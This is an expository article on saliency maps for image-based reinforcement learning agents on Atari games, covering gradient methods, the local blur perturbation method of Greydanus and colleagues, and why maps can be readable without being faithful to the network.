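# Perturbation-based saliency maps as a remedy for uninformative gradient maps in image-based policies

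## Saliency maps and policies that act on images

A saliency map is an overlay on an input image that scores each pixel or region by its influence on a neural network's output. Researchers first made these maps for image classifiers, which assign labels to photographs, and later for networks that play video games from the screen. The simplest method takes the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, but on game-playing networks the result often looks like a scatter of dots. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) proposed another method, which blurs one small region of the screen at a time and measures how much the output changes. The resulting maps put soft patches of colour over balls, paddles and alien ships, and the paper offered a conjecture about why. The conjecture is difficult to judge, in large part because a clear map can still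 be wrong.

### From a frame to an action

An image policy is a network that receives image frames and outputs an action. The agent is the program that carries out that action. Most of the research uses games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, because an emulator can run them and report the score.

In Breakout, a paddle at the bottom of the screen bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Each frame has 210 by 160 pixels in a palette of 128 colours, and the game shows sixty frames a second. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, established the usual way to prepare such frames for a network. They converted each frame to grey, shrank it to 110 by 84 pixels and cropped it to an 84 by 84 square that roughly covers the playing area. They then stacked the last four frames that the agent had received, which made an input of 28,224 numbers.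 A single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving, and *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that the stack makes movement available to the network.

Convolutional layers process this block by sliding small filters across the image, each of which responds to its own pattern wherever that pattern occurs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the code for a typical Atari network, whose three convolutional layers have 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, 64 of 4 by 4, and 64 of 3 by 3. These layers turn the four frames into a 7 by 7 grid with 64 numbers in each cell. Another layer of 512 units combines these numbers, and the final layer has one output for each action the game allows. The seven games that Mnih and colleagues tried in 2013 required between 4 and 18 outputs.

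The meaning of the network's outputs depends on how it was trained. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward at each step, here the change in the game score, and training aims to make the return large. The return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones discounted by a factor γ that is at most 1. The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. A Q-network outputs one Q-value for each action, and the agent takes the action with the largest, apart from occasional random moves during training.

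An actor-critic agent has an actor, which chooses the action, and a critic, which estimates the future reward from the present state, V(s). Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) introduced A3C, the version that Greydanus and colleagues later examined, in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In A3C, the actor and critic usually share every layer except the last. The actor outputs one score, called a logit, for each action. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Adding the same amount to all three logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, so the logits can change without changing the policy.

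A saliency map can also be drawn for the advantage of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how far the action's Q-value exceeds the value of the state. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with the racing game Enduro. On an empty road, it makes no difference whether the car steers left or right, so every advantage is close to zero, however good or bad the position. When another car is directly ahead, the choice matters. Wang and colleagues built a network with separate streams for value and advantage and drew a gradient map for each. The value map highlighted the road, the horizon where new cars appear, and the score. The advantage map was nearly empty until a car was immediately in front. Two maps of the same frame can therefore differ without either being wrong, so interpreting a saliency map requires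 knowing which output it was computed for.

### Why a policy is harder to explain than a classifier

An image classifier labels each photograph independently, but an agent's action helps determine the next frame it receives. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) therefore separates methods that explain a whole policy, a stretch of play, or a single action, and places saliency maps in the last group. A saliency map can show which parts of the current frame affect the policy's output, but not what the action is useful for.

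Rewards are also delayed. Mnih and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that an action may affect the score only thousands of time steps later. In Breakout, the paddle has to start moving well before the ball comes down, and the points come only after the ball has travelled back up to the bricks. Nothing in the frame labels the move as correct. Someone looking at a photograph of a gazelle at least knows where a sensible saliency map should fall, but for a frame of Breakout they can only guess from how people play.

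A single screen does not reveal the whole state of the game, which is why the 2013 network received four frames. Greydanus and colleagues instead gave their agents one 80 by 80 frame at a time and relied on a recurrent layer, an LSTM with 256 units, to carry information forward from earlier frames. A saliency map of the current frame misses any influence from this stored information. To gauge that influence, they shrank the LSTM's stored values by 1 per cent and measured how far the policy shifted. In Pong and Breakout, the shift was largest just before the ball met the paddle. They rightly called the result preliminary, because the policy might be unusually sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

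### Maps from gradients

Suppose a score is a weighted sum of two pixels, S = 3x₁ − 0.1x₂. Raising x₁ by one unit raises the score by 3, while raising x₂ by the same amount lowers it by 0.1. The weights are the saliency map, and pixel 1 has thirty times the influence of pixel 2.

Close to any particular image, a deep network behaves approximately like a weighted sum of the pixels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, built their maps on this approximation, S(x) ≈ w·x + b, where S is the network's score and w is the gradient ∂S/∂x at that image. Each entry of w is the rate at which the score changes when one pixel changes by a tiny amount and all others stay fixed. One backward pass through the network yields every entry. To make a raw gradient map, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute values (for colour images, the largest of the three channels)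 and arranged them in the shape of the image. A network with several outputs has a derivative for each pairing of output and pixel. The table of all these derivatives is the Jacobian, so the literature on agents often calls the method Jacobian saliency.

Several methods keep the gradient but change what they do with it:

- Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, averaged the gradient maps of many copies of an image, each with a little random noise on top.
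- Guided Backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, discards negative gradients on the way back through the network's rectifiers, units that pass positive inputs on and block negative ones.
- Grad-CAM weights each filter's output in the last convolutional layer by its average gradient, adds the results and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse map.
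- Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel holds a portion.

### Maps from perturbations

The other family of methods, based on perturbation, needs no derivatives. These methods run the network on the original image, then run it again with one region altered, repeating this for each region. A region's score is the distance between f(x) and f(x′), where f is the network, x is the original image, and x′ is the image with only that region altered. The map shows each score at its region's location.

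Greydanus and colleagues borrowed an example from earlier work on classifiers, in which a network outputs +1 if a picture contains a robin and −1 if it does not. Removing information from the part of the picture that contains the robin should change the output, and removing it elsewhere should not. The method's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. An 80 by 80 frame has 6,400 pixels, so perturbing the image around every pixel takes 6,400 extra runs of the network, while a gradient map takes a single backward pass.

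The members of this family differ mostly in what they do to the picture:

- Grey-square occlusion covers one part of the image at a time with a plain grey patch.
- LIME perturbs the input in many ways at once and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses, with the copies nearest to the original counting most.
- RISE covers the image with many random masks and averages the masks, each weighted by the output that the network gives for the picture behind it.
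- The local blur method of Greydanus and colleagues softens a small spot and leaves the rest of the frame alone.

Saulières collected studies of reinforcement learning agents up to 2024. Of these, 10 used perturbation maps, 7 used gradient maps, and another 15 used attention mechanisms, which are modules inside the network that weight some parts of the image more than others.

### Readable and faithful

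A saliency map is readable if people can connect it with recognisable objects, and faithful if it marks what the network's output depends on. These properties are different but easy to confuse, because a map that neatly highlights the ball seems to reveal something about the agent.

An image can be readable and have nothing to do with any policy. For example, an edge detector is a classical image-processing method that marks sharp changes in brightness, with no network or training. Run on a frame of Breakout, it would outline the paddle, the ball and the bricks. The outlines would be identical for an expert agent, a hopeless one, or no agent at all, yet a viewer could easily take them as evidence that the agent tracks all three objects.

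*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that the worry applies to methods in use. It compared the output of an edge detector with saliency maps of Inception v3, a photograph classifier, and found some of the maps strikingly similar to that output. It also introduced a parameter-randomisation test, which replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and checks whether the map changes. Raw gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation's stayed almost the same even when all the learned weights had been replaced. This result counts against judging maps by eye, since Smilkov and colleagues had found that Guided Backpropagation gave the sharpest maps of the methods they compared, at least on the images where it worked. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes passing the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive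 explanation method ought to meet, so a pass does not establish that a method is reliable.

A gradient map can also look uninformative but be accurate. If the weighted sum from earlier has thousands of pixels and random weights, its gradient map is white noise, as Adebayo and colleagues observed of such models, but it still shows exactly how the score depends on each pixel. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the scattered pixels in a real classifier's raw gradient map might similarly be central to its decision. They thought it at least as plausible that the derivative fluctuates meaninglessly with tiny changes in the input, but we can't tell which explanation is right by looking at the map.

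There is little evidence for deciding between explanation methods. Of the 238 papers that Saulières counted as directly about explainable reinforcement learning, only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method.

A frame can be treated as a list of 6,400 pixel values, and any alteration of it as a direction in the space of such lists. The gradient is the direction that raises the output fastest. It need not match any change a person would recognise, and may brighten one pixel, darken its neighbour and do the same in a hundred unrelated places. Greydanus and colleagues write that the unconstrained gradient "need not point in a visually meaningful direction". Blurring one spot allows only a local change with an obvious meaning, such as making the position of the ball less certain. They hypothesised that this constraint makes their maps more interpretable. However, the maps could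 be more readable for some other reason, and a readable map could still mislead about the network.

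## Why raw gradient maps scatter on Atari networks

Researchers took gradient maps from photograph classifiers and applied them almost unchanged to game-playing networks. Scattered dots had done little harm on photographs. Simonyan and colleagues, for example, needed only roughly correct maps to locate objects. They treated the brightest 5 per cent of pixels as samples of the object and the dimmest 30 per cent as samples of the background, and a colour-segmentation algorithm filled in the rest. They also averaged ten maps of each photograph, made from cropped and mirrored copies. In a 2013 contest that allowed five guesses per image, their method had an error rate of 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner. That was respectable for a network that had never learned where objects were.

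In work on agents, people began to interpret the maps directly. Wang and colleagues computed the absolute gradients of the value, |∇ₛV(s)|, and of the best action's advantage, |∇ₛA(s, a*)|. They put the grey game frame in an image's green and blue channels and the map in its red channel, so that influential pixels appeared red. They used maps from two moments of Enduro play to illustrate what each stream of the network had learned.

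Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) relied more heavily on gradient maps in *Graying the black box*. One of their Q-networks played Seaquest, in which a submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers. It scored about 5,000 points, while human experts reach about 100,000. They published maps of three frames with a diver within reach. In one frame, the map highlighted the diver, but the agent was shooting at the diver. In another, the map highlighted both a diver and an enemy, and in the third it did not highlight the diver. They took this as a sign that the agent had not learned what divers are for.

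Zahavy and colleagues also found strong gradients on the score digits in several games. In Breakout, the second wall of bricks differs from the first only in the score on display, and the best agents of the time stopped at around 450 of 896 points, roughly one wall. The researchers suspected that the networks' value estimates had come to depend on the digits, and suggested training an agent without the digits. The maps show that the value estimate responds to small changes in the digits, but only an experiment like the one they suggested could settle whether the digits explain the failure on the second wall.

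Gradient maps on agents did not always look bad. *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018) reports maps from a shooting game that highlighted the area around the monster, for both the value and the policy. But Greydanus and colleagues cited the "generally poor quality of Jacobian saliency" as the motive for their own method. Their evidence is a figure that compares gradient maps with local blur maps for an actor-critic agent, with the actor in blue and the critic in red. The comparison is only visual, as the paper gives no scores for either kind of map. The blur maps also had a visual advantage, because the method computes them at every fifth pixel and enlarges the result, so they could hardly have shown single dots.

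Scattered gradient maps matter beyond their appearance because researchers cite saliency maps as evidence for claims about agents' behaviour. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) surveyed the use of saliency maps of all kinds and found 46 such claims in 11 papers.

A raw gradient map correctly shows the effect of tiny changes to single pixels, even when it looks scattered. In Seaquest, surfacing with a diver on board refills the air supply and surfacing without one costs a life, and as Zahavy and colleagues point out, only a few pixels record the difference. An accurate map of a good agent might therefore consist of a few bright specks. A gradient map misleads when a viewer uses it to judge larger changes, such as the ball disappearing, or to explain an output other than the one it was computed for. Some of the proposed causes of scatter only make a map hard to read, while others make it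 misleading even if it looks clear.

### Derivatives that jump between near-identical images

Smilkov and colleagues suspected that gradient maps scatter because the derivatives fluctuate. The derivatives fluctuate because networks built from rectifiers are piecewise linear, so the derivative jumps whenever a change in the image moves it into a different linear region. To demonstrate this, Smilkov and colleagues added faint random noise to a photograph in small steps and tracked the derivatives at one pixel. The final image looked the same as the first, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. Yet the pixel's derivatives for red, green and blue changed markedly, even relative to the largest derivative anywhere in the image.

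A function can have large, erratic derivatives even when its values barely fluctuate. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show this in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* by adding a small, fast wave, ε sin(mx), to a network's loss, the quantity that training reduces. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the wave changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 10. The steep slope is real, but it doesn't indicate how the loss changes when the input changes by a visible amount.

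If this is the cause, averaging the gradient over nearby images should help, and Smilkov and colleagues found that it did. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values gave the clearest maps, and using more than about 50 noisy copies brought little further improvement. But they judged the results by eye, and they acknowledged that averaging might work for some other reason, such as noise affecting different textures differently. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) disputes the explanation, arguing that averaging adds a series of higher-order derivatives to the gradient rather than smoothing it. The disagreement seems smaller than it sounds, because the Taylor series for the average of a smooth function over random noise also contains higher-order derivatives.

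In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied the same kind of fluctuation in untrained networks. Each network took a single number as input and had 200 rectifiers per layer, and the researchers computed its derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed gradually, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, so the derivative at one input was almost no guide to the derivative at the next.

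Their explanation is based on counting paths through the network. Suppose half of the rectifiers in each layer are active for any given input, and a quarter are active for both of two inputs. Then half of the rectifiers active for the first input are also active for the second. A path through L layers that is active for the first input is therefore active for the second with probability 1/2ᴸ, which is also the correlation between the derivatives at the two inputs.

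Going by the formula, shattering seems to be a minor cause of scatter in an Atari network. The network of Wang and colleagues has four layers of rectifiers between the screen and each output, which gives a correlation of about 1/16, compared with about 1 in 17 million for a plain network with 24 such layers. The assumption about shared rectifiers also fits unrelated inputs better than two successive frames of Pong, which presumably activate mostly the same rectifiers. Balduzzi and colleagues state that their analysis applies before training and that shattering should decrease during training.

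Fluctuation may also contribute to the scatter, but it can't fully explain it. Smilkov and Balduzzi both measured how a derivative changes from one input to another, whereas in a scattered map the derivative changes from one pixel to its neighbour within a single image. The weighted sum with random weights has a white-noise map even though its gradient is exactly the same for every image.

### Changes that no game screen contains

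Greydanus and colleagues, who blamed the direction of the gradient, argued that following it tends to move an image off the "manifold" of realistic images. A manifold is a smooth surface, possibly with many dimensions, inside a larger space. Apart from the score, four numbers fix a frame of Pong: the ball's two coordinates and the heights of the two paddles. The frame itself has 6,400 pixels. The frames that the game can produce therefore occupy something like a four-dimensional surface in a space of 6,400 dimensions, and a randomly chosen direction would have, on average, only 1/1,600 of its squared length along that surface. (The picture is a loose one for games, where objects move in whole pixels and the surface is more like a grid of points.)

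Training barely constrains how a network's output changes along input directions in which the frames hardly vary. Suppose two neighbouring pixels belong to the same paddle and are equally bright in every frame. One network computes 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, and another computes 50.5x₁ − 49.5x₂. Whenever x₁ = x₂ the outputs are identical, so the two networks would play identically and earn the same score. The first has a gradient of (0.5, 0.5), which marks the paddle evenly. The second has a gradient of (50.5, −49.5), whose entries are about a hundred times larger and have opposite signs. When this happens across thousands of pixels, the gradient map looks scattered.

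The second network's map is nevertheless accurate, since brightening the first pixel alone by 0.1 does raise the output by 5.05. This sensitivity never matters in play, because the game never brightens one of the two pixels alone. Classifiers have similar sensitivities. Smilkov and colleagues note that a few pixels in each image tend to have far larger gradients than the rest, and that earlier researchers had exploited this to make adversarial examples, images with changes too faint for people to see that cause a classifier to fail. The scattered map could be more useful to someone worried about such attacks.

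Those few extreme pixels can also make the rest of the map look almost black if the brightest one sets the colour scale. Smilkov and colleagues recommend capping the values at the 99th percentile, which would clip the 64 strongest pixels on an 80 by 80 frame. This makes the map easier to read but doesn't change the network.

*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) generalised the idea about direction, proposing that a gradient-based map is more structured and explanatory the more closely it follows the surface of realistic images. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, then worked out when this happens. They started from other researchers' observation about robust classifiers, which are trained to give steady outputs when noise is added to the image. The raw gradients of these networks tend to trace recognisable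 objects without smoothing or other repair.

Their first theorem connects the two facts. Add very faint noise of equal strength σ in every direction. The output then changes by about ∇f·u, where u is the noise, and the average of the squared change is σ²‖∇f‖². If only the part of the noise that leaves the surface is kept, the average is σ²‖∇f_off‖², where ∇f_off is the part of the gradient that points off the surface. Dividing one by the other gives

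‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²,

which is both the share of the network's sensitivity that lies off the surface and the share of its gradient that does. A network has a gradient along the surface exactly when it ignores changes that leave the surface. For the paddle network with weights 50.5 and −49.5, the share is 5,000/5,000.5, or 99.99 per cent. For the network with equal weights it is zero.

This also suggests why robust training produces cleaner gradients. It penalizes sensitivity equally in every direction, but the network needs sensitivity along the surface to fit its training images. The penalty can therefore remove only the sensitivity off the surface without causing mistakes. In the paddle example, it would push the weights from (50.5, −49.5) towards (0.5, 0.5) without changing the outputs on real frames.

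By a second theorem, the gradient of an ideal classifier, one that uses the true probability of every image in every class, is confined to the parts of the image that distinguish the classes, such as the animal and not the grass behind it. Srinivas and colleagues trained real classifiers with three forms of robust training and compared their gradients with those of generative models, which learn what realistic images look like. Classifiers that were more robust off the surface tended to have gradients closer to those of the generative models. More robustness was not always better, and they distinguish weak, well-aligned and excessive regimes, which differ in both gradient alignment and network accuracy.

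The work explains readable gradients well, but it concerns classifiers, and its division of images into object and background is hard to apply to a game. It acknowledges that some image sets have no background in the required sense, because everything in the image carries information about the class. Value estimation in Breakout is probably similar, since nearly every brick affects the points still to be won.

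Robust training also produces a readable map, but it does so by changing the network. A clean gradient map from a robust agent therefore doesn't show that an ordinary agent's scattered map is wrong, and the ordinary agent may well depend on the pixels its map marks. Researchers still haven't settled how much of the scatter reflects pixels the agent depends on. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) calls it uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the learned model or comes from the limitations of the method, and uses SmoothGrad to average it out.

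### Blank where an object matters

Saturation causes the opposite fault, leaving the map blank where it should show something. For example, let f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), where x is the strength of the evidence that a ball is present. The function rises with x until x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2, its value is 1 and its gradient is 0, so a gradient map would leave the ball dark. Setting x to 0, which amounts to removing the ball, lowers f by 1, its full range.

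Smilkov and colleagues describe the general problem as a feature that has a strong effect globally but a small derivative locally. The zero gradient at x = 2 is correct for tiny changes, since slightly more or less evidence there makes no difference. But it is wrong as a measure of whether the network uses the ball, and practice at reading gradient maps would not reveal the error.

Zahavy and colleagues found that the gradient map left a diver in Seaquest unmarked. The network may have had no use for the diver, or it may have detected the diver so firmly that making it slightly fainter would have made no difference. The gradient is near zero in both cases. They also found that the agent's value estimates did not rise when a diver was available, which supports their reading, that the network had no use for the diver, better than the blank patch does.

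Integrated Gradients, which Smilkov and colleagues list among the remedies, adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline image to the real one. In the notation of *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021), the score is (x − x_b) ∫₀¹ f′(x_b + t(x − x_b)) dt, where x_b is the baseline. With a baseline of 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, the full drop in output from x to the baseline. However, the score depends on the choice of baseline, and neither a black screen nor a screen full of noise is a possible frame of Breakout.

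Saturation can also add to the scatter. The probability p of an action changes with that action's logit at the rate p(1 − p), which is 0.22 when p is 67 per cent but only 0.001 when p is 99.9 per cent. A map made from the probabilities of a confident agent is therefore faint everywhere, and rescaling its colours to fill the usual range makes small irregularities look meaningful. Srinivas and Fleuret make a similar point about the loss of a confident classifier, whose gradient is so close to zero that noise left over from training can outweigh it.

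### Logits that change while the policy stays the same

Using logits avoids that problem but introduces another, which Srinivas and Fleuret identified. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that amount differs from image to image. Each logit fᵢ(x) can therefore be replaced with fᵢ(x) + g(x), for any function g, without changing the network's predictions. But this changes the gradient of each logit to ∇fᵢ + ∇g, where ∇g can be anything.

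Suppose an agent has three actions with logits 2, 1 and 0, and we add to each logit the same term g, equal to 50 times the brightness of a pixel in the corner of the screen. The action probabilities stay at 67, 24 and 9 per cent however bright the corner is, because they depend only on the differences between logits. But a gradient map of any one logit highlights the corner strongly. The map is accurate for the logit but misleading about the policy. If g were instead chosen so that the map highlighted the ball, the map would be easier to interpret but just as misleading.

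*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the trick on VGG19, an image classifier. After the alteration, Grad-CAM maps made from the logits consistently highlighted the upper left corner, while maps made from the probabilities did not change.

This proves that logit maps can mislead, but not how often they do. Atari agents are not deliberately built with a corner detector, but A3C's training uses the actor's logits only through the probabilities, so it has no direct way to remove a shared shift that happens to arise. One way to avoid the problem is to use the gradient of the log-probability, ∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the shift's gradient ∇g cancels.

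Q-networks have no softmax, and their outputs estimate expected returns, so training does constrain a shift shared by all actions. That shared component still makes gradient maps harder to interpret. Since Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a), the gradient of every Q-value contains ∇V, which is the same for all actions and doesn't affect which one has the highest value. In Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found an average state value of about 15 and an average gap of only 0.04 between the best action and the next best. Gradients need not have the same proportions as values, but a Q-value map may well show mostly what makes the situation good or bad and very little of what determines the choice of action.

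Logit gradients can be arbitrary, yet they sometimes mark the right object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a classifier's logits also act as a rough model of what images in each class look like, and the gradient reflects this model. To test the idea, they trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The standard version reached 78.0 per cent accuracy. The second was trained to model the images better (72.2 per cent), the third to model them worse (74.9 per cent), and the fourth with a penalty on large gradients (76.6 per cent). They then replaced the pixels that each gradient map ranked as least relevant with the image's average colour and measured accuracy again. It held up best in the second and fourth versions and worst in the third.

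A further test used the maps from all four versions to choose which pixels to paint over for the standard network alone. The maps from the second and fourth versions were better than the standard network's own gradients at identifying pixels it did not need. This fits the suspicion that clear gradient maps depend more on the images than on the decision being studied. It also fits the simpler point that a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and painting over pixels is a large one. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation at all.

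Their argument also applies to any method that alters the image and records the change in a logit. Such a method measures fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x), and adding g changes this to fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x) + g(x′) − g(x), again without affecting the policy. They therefore recommend that tests which delete pixels measure the change in probabilities or in accuracy. Greydanus and colleagues computed their actor maps from logits, so blurring a region instead of differentiating does not remove this weakness.

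## The local blur method, step by step

Researchers altered parts of images to explain classifiers years before anyone tried it on Atari agents. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) asked whether an image classifier located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the photograph and recorded the probability of the correct label at every position. For a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, that probability dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball".

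A grey square removes part of the picture, but it also adds a colour and four sharp edges. The network responds to both changes, and the map can't separate their effects. Greydanus and colleagues point out that a grey square might make a classifier more confident that the picture contains an elephant. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, give the example of a green patch, which might look like grass and so favour animals often pictured on it, such as giraffes. In Breakout, a grey square on the black part of the screen would look rather like an extra brick.

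Every way of removing information has this problem to some degree, but blurring seems to have less of it. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, hid parts of photographs with a plain colour, with noise and with blur, and found that the sharp contrasts of the first two more easily triggered abnormal responses in the network. Their main method searches for the smallest region that, when blurred, stops the network from recognising the object. They also tried a simpler method, the closest forerunner of the local blur method, in which they slid a soft-edged disc, 35 pixels wide, over the photograph and blurred the area beneath it.

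In the paper's *Supplementary Materials*, Fong and Vedaldi predicted that this disc would do better than a hard-edged square of the average colour. They counted how often the brightest point of a map fell on the right kind of object in about 20,000 photographs, and the disc scored only slightly higher, at 45.4 per cent against 44.5 for the square. The disc also had a different shape and softer edges, so we can't attribute the small gain to the blur alone. The test measures whether maps land on objects, which is closer to measuring readability than faithfulness.

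Dabkowski and Gal blended the photograph with a blurred copy of itself:

E = X ⊙ M + A ⊙ (1 − M)

Here X is the photograph, A is the blurred copy, M is a mask with values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The combined image matches the photograph where M is 1 and the blurred copy where M is 0. They warned that blurring removes little from pictures that are already smooth, such as a seashore or mountains.

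### From a frame to a map

Greydanus and colleagues used the same kind of blend on A3C agents. They converted each game frame to greyscale, halved its resolution, cropped it to 80 by 80 pixels, and scaled brightness to between 0 and 1. Four convolutional layers, each with 32 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, reduce the frame to 800 numbers, which go into the LSTM. The LSTM feeds the logits and the value estimate. Each agent trained on 40 million frames, using 20 parallel processes and a discount factor of 0.99.

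To map the frame Iₜ that the agent receives at time t, the method takes six steps:

1. Blur the whole frame with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The filter's standard deviation, σ_A, is 3 pixels. Call the result A(Iₜ, σ_A).
2. Make a mask M(i, j), a round Gaussian spot centred on pixel (i, j). Its variance is 25, so its standard deviation is 5 pixels.
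3. Blend the blurred frame into the original through the mask: Φ(Iₜ, i, j) = Iₜ ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(Iₜ, σ_A) ⊙ M(i, j).
4. Run the network on the blended frame, leaving all earlier frames as they were.
5. Score the change in the output. For the actor, the score is S_π(t, i, j) = ½‖π_u(I₁:ₜ) − π_u(I′₁:ₜ)‖². For the critic, it is S_V(t, i, j) = ½(V(I₁:ₜ) − V(I′₁:ₜ))². Here π_u is the list of logits, V is the value estimate, I₁:ₜ is the sequence of frames so far, and I′₁:ₜ is that sequence with the blended frame at the end.
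6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every fifth pixel across and down. Then enlarge the grid of scores to the size of the game screen and overlay it in colour, blue for the actor and red for the critic.

Suppose the ball is a single pixel of brightness 1 on a black background. The filter spreads its light over nearby pixels, leaving 0.018 at the centre. If the mask peaks at 1 and is centred on the ball, the ball almost disappears. If the mask is centred 5 pixels away, its value at the ball is 0.61, and the ball keeps a brightness of 0.39 × 1 + 0.61 × 0.018, or about 0.40. At 15 pixels, the mask's value at the ball is 0.01, and the ball hardly changes.

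The blur nearly deletes an object this small, rather than only making its position less certain. The same blur removes less of a larger object. For example, a long bar two pixels thick would keep about a quarter of its brightness. Comparing the scores of a ball and a wall of bricks is therefore risky.

In the middle of a large uniform area, such as a black background, blurring changes nothing, so the score is exactly zero for any network. This keeps empty parts of the screen dark and the maps uncluttered, but it also means the method can't detect when an agent relies on an area being empty.

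Suppose blurring the ball changes an agent's three logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 1.5, 1.2 and 0.1. The differences are 0.5, −0.2 and −0.1, and the score is half the sum of their squares, or 0.15. Squaring discards the signs, so the map does not show which actions became more likely. The score can also be high where blurring does not change the policy. If blurring another spot raised all three logits by 1, the action probabilities would stay the same, but that spot would score 1.5, ten times as much as the ball. Greydanus and colleagues chose logits over probabilities because the maps came out sharper.

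The coarse grid in step 6 loses little detail because neighbouring spots overlap. Except near the borders of the frame, every pixel has a mask value of 0.78 or more from at least one spot. The width of the spots limits detail more. Each spot is about 12 pixels wide, measured where the mask falls to half its peak, which is nearly a sixth of the frame's width. When the ball is close to the paddle, a single spot blurs both, and the map can't show which of them mattered.

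### Cost and display

Blurring at 16 positions in each direction takes 256 extra runs of the network per frame, one twenty-fifth as many as blurring at every pixel. Gradient maps need only two backward passes per frame, one for the actor and one for the critic.

Each run returns both the logits and the value estimate, so the same 256 runs can produce both maps. *Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a re-implementation from the saliency-map software library xaitk-saliency, reuses the runs this way. Greydanus and colleagues instead called their scoring routine separately for the actor and the critic. They watched three episodes of 2,000 frames for each game, and even with shared runs, those episodes would need about 1.5 million extra runs per game. The network is small, though, and the runs are independent, so a computer can do many of them at once.

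Their notebook also shows how they made the gradient maps for comparison. For the actor, they added up the gradients of all the logits, weighting each gradient by its logit. An action with a logit of zero therefore contributed nothing to the map, however likely the agent was to choose it. Other gradient maps of the same agent, such as one for the log-probability of the chosen action, might have looked better or worse.

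For display, the actor's blur map was scaled by 200 and the critic's by 100, and the two gradient maps by 1 and 15. Because these factors differ, a viewer can compare brightness within one map but not between maps. A bright blue patch for the actor and a faint red one for the critic do not show that the actor depends on something more than the critic does.

### Strategies in Space Invaders and Breakout

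Greydanus and colleagues used the saliency maps to work out how three agents played, one each for Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. All three scored well above human level. The researchers watched the videos and noted what stood out, without knowing the right answers in advance. A separate test had a known answer because they had planted a cue in the frames.

The researchers could not tell from ordinary video of Space Invaders whether the agent was spraying shots at dense groups of aliens or picking individual targets. The saliency maps suggested that it picked targets. The actor's map highlighted a particular alien, the agent then shot at it, and the critic's map highlighted the same alien shortly before the points arrived. The researchers say the actor's initial focus on the alien is somewhat hard to see, because the critic's map was still marking another alien that the agent had just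 destroyed.

Both maps also tended to highlight the area above the agent's ship. Greydanus and colleagues suggest that this area may help the agent determine whether it has cover from enemy fire or a clear shot. Cover fits the method better as an explanation, because a clear shot requires empty space and blurring empty space changes nothing. The scores there must come from shields, bullets or other objects that the blur reaches.

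In Breakout, strong agents dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it and scores quickly. The site of the tunnel appeared suddenly in the saliency maps, although Greydanus and colleagues had expected it to stand out from early in the game. In one example, the critic's map was nearly empty, but 20 frames later it highlighted the far left of the wall and kept doing so for the next 70 frames. The researchers describe this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode".

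But the critic doesn't choose the actions. Its map shows that the value estimate depended on that part of the wall, which would also happen if the critic assigned a high value to a gap that the ball had opened by chance. xaitk-saliency also found that holes in the wall strongly affected the value estimate in Breakout, and inferred that the agent had learned to make them. The re-implementation used one of the trained networks that Greydanus (2017) had made available in *visualize atari*, so this isn't evidence from a second agent.

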